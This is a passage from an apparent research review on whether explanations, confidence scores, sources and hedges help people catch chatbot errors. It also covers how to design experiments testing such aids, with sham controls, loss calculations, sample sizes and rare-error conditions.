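All of these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if those judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of two-sided arguments on the share of wrong answers accepted would run from a decrease of about 21 percentage points to an increase of about 7.

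People's opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72% for two-sided arguments and 57% for traces. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not, but they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67% of the time).

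Arguments for and against an answer may also make people who know the subject less accurate. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged correctly 80% of the time with the answer alone but 62% with the arguments. These subgroups were small, self-selected and made up of different people.

### A whole document, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied people who could check an AI's output. The 162 participants reviewed details that the AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong.

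One group could open the whole article. A second saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method picked for sharing the most relevant words with the answer. A third saw a language model's explanation. The next table applies each group's results to 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. The error counts and the values of d' and c come from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
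|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 of 70 | 11 of 70 | 1 of 70 |
| d' | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Time for 100 answers | 76 min | 55 min | 42 min |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The main result is that people with explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people with the article. Overall accuracy hides this, since it did not differ significantly between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%). People with explanations also accepted nearly every right answer, but this offset only about half of the extra missed errors. The explanations mainly made people accept more answers, and barely changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

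If the model were right more than about 82% of the time, people shown explanations would have the highest overall accuracy, even though they would miss 60% of its errors. A company that measured only accuracy could then choose the display that was worst at catching errors.

All three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the article. Passages may also leave out part of the evidence for a longer answer, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people then tend to reject the answer.

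The test was unfair to explanations because the researchers instructed the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway, but a model asked to judge whether each answer was correct would probably have caught more errors. The result is still relevant to products in which a model defends its own answer, and it is consistent with the harm from wrong explanations reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*.

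Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which participants had not opened the material, so their results show how evidence affects people who look at it. The click rates from Kim and colleagues indicate how many people don't look at it.

### Prompts to check each sentence

A tool can also push people to check an answer without giving them a verdict. *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026), from the Wonder Lab at KAIST, a South Korean university, describes one such tool, which adds a prompt to each sentence of a chatbot's answer. The prompts suggest what to check, based on common patterns of hallucination. In a study with 16 people, the prompts significantly improved people's ability to filter out false claims, but required more time and mental effort than a judge model's verdicts.

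The lab says the prompts build lasting habits of checking. To show this, researchers would have to test people again later, without the tool. People may also start to skip prompts that appear on every sentence, just as they may ignore a fixed warning over time.

### The argument from the cost of checking

These results suggest that an aid works when it makes checking cheaper and fails when it takes the place of checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A simple version of this idea is that checking is worthwhile when

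p × s × L > k

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, s is the share of errors that the check would catch, L is the cost of accepting an error and k is the cost of the check. If 20% of answers are wrong, a check catches half of the errors and each error costs an hour, then checking is worth up to six minutes per answer.

Links and passages reduce k. With an accurate warning, the user knows that p is high for a particular answer. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer makes p seem lower than it is, so she stops checking when she should continue. The formula also helps explain why so few people clicked in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Participants received the same payment whether or not their answers were right, so an error cost them nothing.

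Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument with mazes. Participants picked the real exit from four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so people could check it by following the line.

The drawn route reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The same route written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because it took a lot of effort to follow. Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, as expected from the argument, since a larger bonus raises L.

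Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, found a similar pattern in earlier research. A person and an AI together did better than either alone in all five comparisons where the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's advice and confidence score were enough to produce this gain without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public.

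Some evidence doesn't fit the claim. The KAIST prompts helped even though they made checking slower. People used links less with the argument diagram tested by Villavicencio and colleagues, but they did not accept more wrong answers as a result. The two-sided arguments in the study by Palod and colleagues may have improved judgement even though people had nothing to check the answers against.

An aid can also successfully replace checking if it is accurate enough. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, players did very well by following hedges that were always correct. The danger is replacing a check with something less reliable, such as a model's defence of its own answer.

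In the results from Irons and colleagues, people using explanations saved about 34 minutes per 100 answers compared with people using the whole article, but accepted ten more wrong answers. People using passages saved about 21 minutes and accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than those using the article, but rejected about five more right ones.

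## How to validate an aid: comparisons, outcomes and controls

In the study by Irons and colleagues, explanations saved time but led people to accept more wrong answers. That might be acceptable for trivia questions but not for drug doses, so a trial has to measure both errors and time. It also has to show whether people respond to the aid's information or would react the same way to any display.

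### Five groups and what each comparison identifies

Suppose a company wants to show a confidence percentage under each of its chatbot's answers. To test this, researchers can randomly assign people to five groups that all see the same questions and answers.

| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| No aid | The answer alone |
| Real aid | The answer with the detector's score |
| Sham aid | The answer with a score shuffled from another answer |
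| Perfect aid | The answer with 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong |
| Sources | The answer with links or passages, but no score |

Comparing people who see the real aid with people who see no aid measures the total effect, which a company needs to know before launching the aid. This comparison can't show whether the effect comes from the information in the aid's scores, because seeing any percentage might remind people that the model can be wrong.

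Comparing the sham aid with no aid measures the effect of the display without useful information. People's expectations can contribute to this effect. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which players found a game more immersive after reading a sham description of the system. Of the 27 publications it reviews, 11 compared a sham with a baseline, but only four compared a sham with a working system.

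Comparing the real aid with the sham, which shuffles the same scores among the answers, isolates the value of the information. Both groups see equally many low percentages, and only the match between score and answer differs. Kapoor and colleagues used random scores that varied more than some of their real ones, so their comparison isolated the information less cleanly.

Researchers should reshuffle the flags for each participant, since a single shuffle can be informative by chance. With 20 answers, five of them wrong and five flagged, a random shuffle puts at least three of the flags on wrong answers about 7% of the time. For highlights, researchers can move the colour to other phrases of similar length. Written reasons are harder to shuffle, because a comment about Hearst Castle under an answer about the drug labetalol would show participants that the aid is a sham.

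*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) compared judgements made with no explanation, a real explanation and a placebo explanation. Judges were correct 45% of the time with no explanation, 48% with a real one and 46% with a placebo, and the differences were not significant. But the judges were two language models, so we can't tell from these results how people would react.

To justify a launch, an aid should outperform having no aid as well as the sham. If seeing percentages makes people reject many right answers, accurate percentages may undo only part of the damage. People could then do better with the aid than with the sham, but worse than with no aid.

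If even the perfect aid is no better than no aid, as with the highlights on wrong facts that Do and Geyer tested, the company should change the display before paying for a better detector. If the perfect aid is much better than the real one, a better detector may be worth the money.

Finally, comparing the real aid with sources alone shows whether the detector adds anything to material that people can check themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison at Google DeepMind. The AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten groups, averaging about 72 people each, judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

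The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time. Unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. Showing people search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, significantly better than either no aid or a verdict with a confidence score. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did not do significantly better than with no aid.

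The sources therefore helped more than the verdicts, but this comparison was made on the sentences where the verdicts were weakest. The experiment had no sham or perfect aid, so it can't show how much better people would have done with accurate verdicts in the same display.

### Two rates and three costs

The primary outcome should be how much the aid changes people's acceptance of right answers and, separately, of wrong answers, compared with no aid. Reporting both changes keeps researchers from mistaking general suspicion for better judgement. They can also calculate d' and c from the same acceptance rates. User ratings can't replace these measures. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), web search results helped people detect hallucinations but lowered their opinion of the model.

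An aid often improves one rate and worsens the other. To decide whether the trade is worthwhile, researchers can estimate the average loss per answer:

loss = w × A0 × E + (1 − w) × (1 − A1) × R + T

Here w is the share of answers that are wrong, and A0 and A1 are again the acceptance rates for wrong and right answers. E is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, R is the cost of rejecting a right one, and T is the cost of the time spent checking, averaged over all answers.

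In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 answers are wrong. A user who rejects a right answer spends five minutes finding the answer elsewhere.

| | No aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 30% |
| Errors accepted | 12 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 8 |
| Checking time | 10 min | 40 min |
| Total loss if an error costs 60 minutes | 750 min | 440 min |
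| Total loss if an error costs 3 minutes | 66 min | 98 min |

In both cases, the aid prevents six errors but adds four needless rejections and half an hour of checking. Overall, using it saves more than five hours if each error wastes an hour, but loses about half an hour if each error wastes three minutes. It breaks even when each error wastes about eight minutes.

The break-even point also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved in the same way, an error would have to waste about 36 minutes to justify the aid.

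Researchers seldom know exactly how harmful an error is, so they should calculate the loss under a range of assumptions about that harm. Medical researchers do something similar with decision curves, which show how a test's benefit varies with how much worse the user considers a missed disease than an unnecessary treatment. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend a test if it has the highest benefit across a range of these preferences. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor's willingness to treat reveals such a preference. Treating everyone with at least a 5% risk of disease implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

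The same reasoning gives a rule for a single answer. If p is the chance that the answer is wrong, accepting it has an expected loss of p × E, and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × R. A user who does no further checking should therefore reject the answer when p is above R / (E + R). In the example, that threshold is about 8% if an error wastes an hour and about 63% if it wastes three minutes.

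### How well an ideal user would do

When an aid fails to improve decisions, either its signal is too weak or people are misusing a good signal. To distinguish these cases, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, compares participants with a hypothetical ideal user who knows how often each signal goes with a right answer and always makes the choice with the best expected result.

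The baseline for the comparison should be the better of two fixed policies: always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer. The gap between this baseline and the ideal user is the most anyone could gain by deciding case by case. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly defines the value of information as how much a signal would reduce a person's loss if they used it optimally. That value is never negative because an ideal user can ignore a useless signal, though real users may not ignore one.

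Suppose participants disagree with the AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60. The aid marks half of the AI's answers "high confidence" and half "low confidence". The table shows two possible detectors.

| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| AI right when marked high | 32 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| AI right when marked low | 28 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct if a person always follows the AI | 60 | 60 |
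| Correct for the ideal user | 60 | 80 |
| Correct for participants | 60 | 60 |

The weak signal carries some information, but it can't improve this decision. The AI is more likely than the person to be right under either label, so even the ideal user always follows the AI. The company needs a better detector. With the strong signal, the ideal user follows the answers marked high, overrides those marked low and gets 80 right, a gain of 20 points. Participants gain nothing, so the company should look for a problem with the display, the instructions or people's motivation.

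Guo and colleagues also divide the lost points into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. Suppose participants with the strong signal get their 60 correct answers by following the AI on 40 of the answers marked high and 30 of those marked low. They follow it 70 times, while the ideal user follows it 50 times and gets 80 right. Someone who followed it 70 times but chose the best 70 answers to follow would get 72 right. Of the 20 lost points, eight are therefore reliance loss and the other 12 are discrimination loss.

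Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reanalyse data from an earlier experiment with LSAT questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. The reanalysis showed that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making people more suspicious in general would hardly have helped.

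In the hotel-review study, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal user gained little from combining human and AI judgements. Researchers can detect this problem before recruiting anyone by simulating an ideal user on the planned questions.

A benchmark based on an ideal user can be too high when every answer is a unique text, because a user who treats each text as a separate signal can memorise which answers were right. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and testing the resulting rule on held-out data. If an aid shows a percentage, researchers could group the scores into bands.

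Simple rules are another useful comparison. Peh and colleagues use the term "AI floor" for the score of someone who uses the strategy that takes the least effort, such as submitting the AI's own output, and they recommend using the low-effort strategy that scores highest. With a detection aid, this may be to accept every unflagged answer and reject every flagged one. If participants do worse than this rule, the company might do better to apply the rule directly.

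When participants do worse than the ideal user, this proves misuse only if they had the information they needed. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI. Only ten gave participants enough information for a rational person to work out the best choice. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that when the AI's quality is unknown, even a rational person has difficulty finding a rule that uses its advice and guarantees a gain.

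Researchers should tell participants how often the model is right, what the aid's score means and how their decisions will be judged. They can also ask participants to estimate the probability that an answer is right when they decide whether to accept it. If a participant sees a low score and still estimates 90%, she may have misread or disbelieved the score. If she estimates 20% and accepts the answer anyway, the problem is how she made the decision.

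### Scepticism, checking and reliance

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A customer in this position might never doubt the chatbot, might doubt it but not look further, or might look and miss the right page. The first failure needs a more noticeable warning, the second an easier check, and the third a clearer source. Researchers can't distinguish these failures if they record only the final decision.

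All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Even when an aid was meant to make people doubt an answer or check it, researchers often inferred the doubt or checking from people's final decisions. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring reliance, verification and scepticism separately, and distinguishing attempted checks from successful ones.

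| Stage | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Scepticism | Before the decision, ask how likely the answer is to be right, or whether it needs checking |
| Attempted check | Log opened links, searches, time on each source and follow-up questions |
| Successful check | Ask for the passage that confirms or contradicts the answer |
| Reliance | Log whether the person accepts the answer, rejects it or says "I don't know" |

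Asking people how sceptical they are can change their behaviour. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people each answered six hard questions about details in films. One experiment asked for a confidence rating after every question. In that experiment, people who had no AI advice and were not paid for accuracy said "I don't know" 17% of the time, compared with 32% to 44% in the four experiments without ratings. The researchers suspected that the ratings had encouraged guessing. A study can test for such an effect by asking only a random half of its participants for ratings and comparing the two halves.

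An "I don't know" option is worth including. In the first of these experiments, access to AI reduced use of this option from 36% to 6%, a change that a forced choice between two answers would have hidden.

Logs are a better record of whether people checked an answer than their memories are. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* put links and a search tool inside the task to record people's checks. Logs can still miss a search on a phone, and being watched may increase checking. People clicked on sources at a rate of 63.8% in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, compared with 25.8% in their online experiment, although the tasks also differed.

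Other behavioural traces can show how carefully people read. In a study of 77 people by Liu and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, over-reliance was associated with copying whole paragraphs and skipping the initial reading of the task.

### The detector's misses and false alarms

An average over all answers can hide what happens when the detector fails. Suppose people without an aid accept 60% of wrong answers. With an aid that catches half of the wrong answers, they accept only 20% of those it catches. If they still accept 60% of those it misses, they accept 40% of wrong answers overall. But if the lack of a warning reassures them and they accept 80% of those it misses, the overall figure is 50%, which halves the benefit.

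Researchers should report how often people accept four kinds of answer: wrong with a warning, wrong without one, right with a warning and right without one. They should compare each rate with the rate for the same answers in the no-aid group. Comparing errors with and without warnings inside the real-aid group would be misleading, because a detector may mainly catch errors that people would have noticed anyway.

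Jain and colleagues divided their results according to whether the fact-checker's verdict was right. When it was right, people who saw only the search results and evidence judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When it was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% for unaided people, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the reasoning and verdict had opposite effects that were hidden in the overall average. It raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong.

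This split combines misses and false alarms, since a wrong verdict can either pass a false sentence (a miss) or flag a true one (a false alarm). To compare the two fairly, researchers need similar material for both. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes an experiment that used nearly all the same images for false alarms as for misses. A test of chatbot answers could use a right and a wrong version of each answer, with a false alarm on the right version and a miss on the wrong one.

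Researchers can also plant detector errors when real ones are too rare. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos, then saw an AI judge's scores and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They analysed nine changed scores that were too generous, similar to misses, and 17 that were too harsh, similar to false alarms. They measured whether experts disagreed with a planted score separately from whether the experts moved their own ratings towards it. The disagreement ratings distinguished planted scores from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.77.

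### Plans and payments

Comparing five groups in pairs gives ten comparisons, and doing this for two acceptance rates gives 20 tests. Even if no display had any effect, about one of these tests would be significant at the usual 5% level. *Preregistration*, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, stops researchers from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. For a detection aid, the plan should name the main comparison, the warning threshold, the range of error costs and the rules for excluding participants. It should also state the largest drop in acceptance of right answers that the researchers would tolerate.

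Preregistration also lets readers see which predictions failed. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that paying for accuracy would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of their three experiments on payment supported the predicted weakening.

Payment did affect reliance. The paid groups in these experiments gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the first two experiments, payment reduced the average number of times people requested the AI's misleading advice, out of six, from 5.44 to 4.93 and from 5.27 to 4.53. In all three, it raised the accuracy of people who had access to the AI, for example from 10% to 17%. An experiment without such payments may therefore exaggerate over-reliance. But Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked for answers elsewhere,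 so the gain in accuracy may reflect more independent thought or more checking.

Many experiments don't reward good decisions. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of decisions made with AI. Of the 88 that described the parts of their payment scheme, 41 mentioned only a fixed payment.

Hullman and colleagues recommend using the same scoring rule to pay participants and to evaluate them. Suppose the bonus treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as equally bad, but the researchers' loss formula weights the first mistake 12 times as heavily as the second. A participant who accepts an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong maximises her expected bonus, but makes a bad decision under the formula. The bonus should weight the two mistakes in the same ratio as the formula.

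### Misleading people with a sham

If researchers shuffle confidence scores across answers, a wrong drug dose can appear with the label "Confidence: 95%", and a participant may remember the dose. Even if she doesn't, she has spent time considering a number the researchers knew was meaningless.

Researchers can reduce the harm by testing aids on harmless or invented material, such as the fictional company documents that Kamei and colleagues used. They can tell participants beforehand that some of them will see uninformative scores. Afterwards, they should explain which scores were shuffled and give everyone the correct answers, including people who had no aid, since they saw the same wrong answers.

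Telling participants in advance that a score may be meaningless gives them good reason to put less weight on real scores. If everyone who sees scores gets the same notice, the comparison remains fair, but the real aid may look less useful than it would in a product. Dong and colleagues gave only a general instruction, "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", and didn't mention the planted scores. This keeps the task more realistic but leaves researchers more to disclose afterwards.

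Testing an aid without a sham can also mislead people. A company might mistake a general rise in caution for useful information and release a score that, like HILL's, barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Its users would not have agreed to take part in an experiment, and nobody would correct them afterwards. That risk justifies a sham in a controlled study where participants consent and are corrected afterwards, but not in a live medical chatbot. There, the company can compare the real aid with sources and with no aid, and use a separate laboratory study to measure how much the score's information helps.

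## How to validate an aid: models, users, subjects and real use

Even an experiment that includes a sham aid and a perfect aid can mislead a company if it covers only one model, a few questions and one kind of user. In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, for example, the main result came from one question about the Toyota 4Runner. Researchers have to repeat an experiment across the models, questions and people the aid will be used with before they call its result general.

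### What has to vary

A detector that works on one model can fail on another, and some models' errors are more plausible to readers than others'. A test should therefore include several current models. It should also collect more than one answer from each model to the same question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. A researcher who collects one answer per question would count many questions that a model answers unreliably as ones it can answer.

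Testing several detectors with the same display shows how good a detector has to be for the display to help. In the puzzle game used by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges helped when they appeared only on wrong moves but did harm when they followed the model's own uncertainty. The display starts to help somewhere between these two signals, but an experiment with only two can't show where. Researchers could give separate groups flags from detectors with AUROCs of about 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. If decisions improve only with the best of these, the company knows roughly what AUROC a detector needs.

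Researchers usually pick questions by hand, often because the questions are hard or the model gets them wrong. This makes it unclear which other questions the results apply to. It is better to define a subject, such as all questions about drug doses that users sent in one month, draw questions from it at random, and keep every question drawn, including dull and ambiguous ones.

The sample should cover easy subjects as well as hard ones, because people react differently to errors on each. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment in which people thought a model was less accurate if its errors were on tasks described as easy rather than difficult. Someone who has just seen a chatbot get an easy question wrong may therefore doubt its next answers more, with or without an aid.

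Studies should report results for experts and laypeople separately. An expert can reject many false answers from memory, so an aid has less to add, and checking its false alarms may take her more time than the aid saves. Experts still need testing, because *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a review which found that they too miss problems that an imperfect aid fails to flag and follow its wrong advice, and that training and instructions had not prevented this.

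### Hedges in other languages

Most experiments on hedges and confidence scores used English, but a phrase such as "I think" may be a weaker warning in a language whose speakers hedge often. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether this is so in two steps.

They first gave 7,494 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and two Llama models, all from 2024, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include a phrase of certainty or doubt in each answer. The models broadly followed how speakers of each language express certainty and doubt. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, while in Mandarin 80% were strong.

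The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. The task was otherwise the same as Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, where people see only the opening words of an answer.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
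| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Product of the two rates | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The Japanese speakers relied on phrases of every strength, even weak ones, more in Japanese than in English. Differences between people can't explain this, because the same people answered in both languages. A developer who adjusted a chatbot's hedges until English readers responded well would probably give Japanese readers too weak a warning. But everyone in the study spoke fluent English, and people who speak only Japanese may respond differently.

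Rathi and colleagues calculated the last row, "overreliance risk", rather than observing it. The two rates come from different questions, and multiplying them assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. The row also covers only strongly worded answers. These made up at most 41% of GPT-4o's answers in Japanese, compared with 53% in German, so the table doesn't show that Japanese users accept more wrong answers overall.

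### How many people

Suppose that people without an aid accept 50% of wrong answers, and a company wants to be able to detect a fall to 40%. Each group then needs this many judgements of wrong answers:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

The formula assumes that all 384 judgements are independent. But some people are trusting and others wary, so one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each person judges m wrong answers, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρ, researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6. Each group then needs about 615 judgements from 154 people.

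The 0.2 is an assumption, though at least a realistic one, and a company should replace it with a figure from a pilot study. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of real chats, found a correlation of 0.207 in whether users questioned an answer, although this was between replies in the same conversation.

| Wrong answers per person | People per group | Answers each person sees if 50% are wrong | Answers each person sees if 5% are wrong |
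|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 154 | 8 | 80 |
| 8 | 116 | 16 | 160 |
| 20 | 93 | 40 | 400 |

Each extra answer a person judges helps less than the one before. Even if each person judged an unlimited number of wrong answers, the company would still need 77 people per group.

Many published experiments are smaller than this. Villavicencio and colleagues had 48 people per group, each shown four wrong answers. At a correlation of 0.2, the smallest change they had an 80% chance of detecting was about 18 percentage points.

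The company also has to check that the aid doesn't make people reject right answers. If people accept 90% of right answers, ruling out a drop of five percentage points takes about 445 judgements per group (with a one-sided 5% test, 80% power and no true drop). If each person judges four right answers and the correlation is the same, each group needs 178 people, which is more than it takes to detect the benefit.

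### How many questions

Recruiting more participants doesn't make up for testing too few questions. An aid may work well on a wrong date and badly on a wrong argument, so its effect on four wrong answers may differ from its effect across the whole subject. Giving both groups the same questions cancels out differences in general difficulty, but not differences in how much the aid helps on each question.

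In an invented example, an aid lowers acceptance of wrong answers by an average of 10 points across a subject, and the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the researchers test only four wrong answers, the choice of questions alone gives their estimate of the average effect a standard error of 15/√4, or 7.5 points. With a million participants, they could measure the effect on those four answers almost perfectly, but they would know little more about the rest of the subject.

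With 40 wrong answers, this standard error falls to 2.4 points. Each participant can still judge only four of them, chosen at random. To keep 80% power for the whole subject, the company needs about 275 people per group instead of 154. With 100 wrong answers, it needs about 187. The analysis should also let the aid's effect vary from question to question. Otherwise, the confidence interval will apply only to the questions in the test and will be too narrow for the whole subject.

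### When errors are rare

In many experiments, about half of the answers are wrong, because this yields many errors from few participants. Current models make far fewer errors on easy questions. The top five models in the test by Kelly and colleagues got only 2% to 4% wrong on a single try. Even this may be high for everyday easy questions, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries.

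At a 5% error rate, a person has to read 80 answers to see four errors on average, which takes 80 minutes at one minute per answer.

People also behave differently when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which about half of the images contained a target and searches in which 30% or fewer did. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to say there was none. Their response criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be inflated.

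Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When the students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote of seven students seemed to do even worse, because most of them were biased towards answering "not cancerous".

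For a chatbot user, the equivalent of "no target" is accepting the answer. Suppose people in an experiment with many errors accept 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of 1 and a c of −0.5. If errors are rarer in real use, and this moves c to −1 but leaves d' unchanged, people will accept 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones. The experiment would then understate over-reliance in real use by 19 percentage points.

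Chatbot users can skip checking an answer, unlike luggage screeners, who have to look at every image. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on automation in which operators checked a system less as its failures became rarer. If users stop opening sources, their sensitivity (d') may fall along with their criterion (c).

Less checking can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer a task in which checking every line of a financial brief took 27 minutes and missing an error lost ten hours. With those figures, checking everything saves time only if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. Someone who uses a model with a 2% error rate may therefore be right to check less, so researchers should judge users by the total time they lose to checking and missed errors, not by the number of errors they catch.

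Feedback and planted errors can make an experiment even less like real use. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people learned the truth after every trial, perhaps because the feedback reminded them that targets were rare. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, so their criterion may shift less.

Feedback can also make people more suspicious. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous in every group. Workers missed fewer of the cancerous cells when half of the cells they got feedback on were cancerous than when 20% were. An experiment that gives feedback on answers that are wrong half the time may likewise make participants more suspicious than a product's users would be.

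Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays had one. The students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on each. Many countries require airports to use a similar method, in which software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags.

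If a company planted false answers in its chatbot to keep users alert, and corrected each one immediately, users might learn to spot only the kinds of error that it planted. In a second experiment by Becker and colleagues, the benefit of planting targets was mostly limited to targets that matched the planted ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planting errors in a test of an aid has another drawback, because it raises the error rate that participants experience.

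### A two-stage test

A company can deal with rare errors by testing in two stages. In the first stage, half of the answers are wrong, and researchers compare all five groups: no aid, the real aid, a sham aid, a perfect aid and sources. With 154 people per group and eight answers each, this stage takes 6,160 judgements.

Aids that beat both the sham and no aid go on to the second stage, where people see answers at the model's natural error rate. Participants work over several days and get no more feedback than the product gives. At a 5% error rate, comparing just the real aid with no aid requires 24,640 judgements from groups of the same size. This stage shows whether people still respond to a warning after dozens of false alarms, and how much their criterion has changed since the first stage.

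If the second stage is too expensive, researchers can randomly assign people to see answers with error rates of 50%, 25% or 10%. If the aid's benefit shrinks steadily as errors become rarer, they have reason to expect little benefit at 2%.

### A model's score does not predict how its users do

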